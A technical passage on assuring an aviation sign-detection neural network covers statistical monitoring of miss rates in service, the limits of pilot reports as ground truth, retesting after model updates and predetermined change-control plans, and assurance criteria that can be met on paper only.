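Suppose the detector misses exactly 2 signs in 10,000 and the rate then doubles to 4 in 10,000. The airline wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and at least a 90% chance of noticing the doubling. Over 62,000 approaches, the airline should expect 12.4 misses at the old rate and 24.8 at the new one. If the misses are independent, an alarm at 19 or more misses satisfies both conditions.

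The next table gives the equivalent figures for larger increases. It compares the earlier fleet of 500 aircraft, which makes 4,000 approaches a day, with an airline with 20 aircraft, which makes 160 a day.

| New miss rate | Approaches needed | Misses that trigger the alarm | 500 aircraft | 20 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old rate | 62,000 | 19 | 16 days | 13 months |
| 5 times | 6,700 | 4 | 2 days | 6 weeks |
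| 10 times | 2,700 | 3 | Less than a day | 17 days |

Small airlines should therefore pool their data, but even pooling isn't enough for stricter limits. If a missed sign were a major failure, with a limit of 2 in a million, it would take more than four years of data from the large fleet to detect a doubling in the rate of missed signs.

Repeated checks also produce false alarms. In a year, the large fleet would complete about 23 evaluation periods of 62,000 approaches each. Over that year, a detector exactly at the limit would have about a 70% chance of triggering at least one alarm, even if its miss rate never changed. A detector with one-tenth of the limit's miss rate would average about one miss per period and would almost never trigger an alarm.

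### When nobody knows the right answer

These calculations assume that the airline can count every miss. It can for no-entry signs, because the survey that provides the ground truth in the test also provides it in service, as long as the survey is current. But many learned components, such as one that looks for people on the taxiway, can't be checked against a survey or map.

The airline might then rely on reports from pilots. If pilots report one miss in ten, the airline needs 620,000 approaches to notice a doubling of the miss rate, which would take the small airline more than ten years. If pilots gradually report less, and the share of misses they report halves while the miss rate doubles, the number of reports stays the same. Pilots are also least likely to report the most dangerous misses, because a pilot who overlooked the sign too doesn't know there was anything to report.

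The airline could track indirect measures that are available immediately, such as the share of approaches the component rejects, the average confidence score, or the brightness of the images. A sudden change in any of them is a reason to investigate. But a steady value is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since a network can give high scores to signs it misreads. Without ground truth, an applicant can promise to monitor for changes in conditions, but shouldn't claim to monitor the miss rate.

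### Updating the model

When engineers change conventional software, they can focus retesting on the requirements linked to the changed code, but retraining a network can change its output for any image. How much the applicant has to repeat therefore depends on the type of change.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | All performance, calibration, robustness and alarm criteria, and the process criteria for any new data |
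| Same network on a new processor | Performance on the test recordings, timing, and any proofs or exhaustive checks that depend on rounding |
| Confirmation rule changed from 6 to 5 detections | Missed signs, false alerts and timing, using stored outputs of the network |
| New temperature scaling | Calibration, and rejections if they depend on the score |
| New airport, same software | Whether the test data are still representative, and performance at the new airport |

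A retrained network must meet the limits for individual conditions again before it is approved, even if its average has improved. Suppose the old network missed the sign in 1,000 of 10,000 test images and the new one misses it in 800. The new one may have corrected 500 of the old misses and introduced 300 new ones. If most of those 300 images were taken in fog, the update has made the detector more dangerous in fog.

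The service record also has to restart for the new version. Suppose the old version missed 50 signs in 500,000 approaches, and the new version misses 10 in its first 10,000. That is five times the limit of 2 per 10,000, but the combined rate is only about 1.2 per 10,000, so a monitor that pools the two versions would miss the breach.

Repeating the whole approval for every update is slow and may discourage makers from correcting known weaknesses. The regulator and the maker can instead agree on a plan for changes in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If an update follows the plan, the maker can release it without a new submission.

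A plan for the sign detector could allow retraining on more images from airports already in Annex A, but exclude new sign designs and any use of the output for automatic braking. It would specify the test recordings, the limits for each condition, and how to return to the previous version if the update performs badly in service. Any other change would need normal approval. In aviation, the authority would first have to accept such an arrangement.

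The plan should compare each update with the version that the authority originally approved. If each update's miss rate may be up to 10% higher than the previous version's, seven updates can almost double it. The plan should also limit the number of test attempts on the same secret recordings and provide for new recordings.

### Criteria met in form only

One technique that Graydon and Holloway examined judges whether a hazard log is trustworthy using four questions, including whether someone other than the author verified the log and whether there is information on the competence of the staff. Graydon and Holloway imagine a log written by one incompetent engineer and verified by another. The files document their long record of incompetence in detail, and their manager has documented that they work independently. The answer to every question is a confident yes, so the technique could rate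 the log as highly trustworthy. An assessor should be suspicious of any criterion that a team can meet by producing a document, regardless of what the document contains.

The laboratory can check the criterion by applying it to a component that should fail. For example, it could train a second sign detector without images of rain and put it through the same test. If this detector passes, the test probably contains too little rain or the limit is too lenient.

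Earlier drafts of the criterion can also show whether it was loosened to fit the results. If an early draft allowed a miss rate of 3%, the final version allows 5%, and the team measured 4.2% in between, the assessor should ask for a safety reason for the change. The assessor should also review excluded recordings. If the detector performs much worse on approaches excluded for "camera faults" than on the others, some of those faults may have been ordinary glare.

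A long list of doubts in the assurance case is a warning sign if the team answered all of them with documents it already had. A serious search for reasons the system might be unsafe should raise at least a few doubts that lead to a new test, a restriction or a design change.

Monitoring can also be a formality if it checks too few cases to reveal a higher miss rate. Suppose an airline checks 1,000 random approaches a month against the limit of 2 misses in 10,000. A detector at the limit would have no misses in about 82% of months, and one with twice that miss rate would have none in about 67%. Before approval, the assessor should ask how likely the monitoring plan is to trigger an alarm if the miss rate doubles, and how long that would take.
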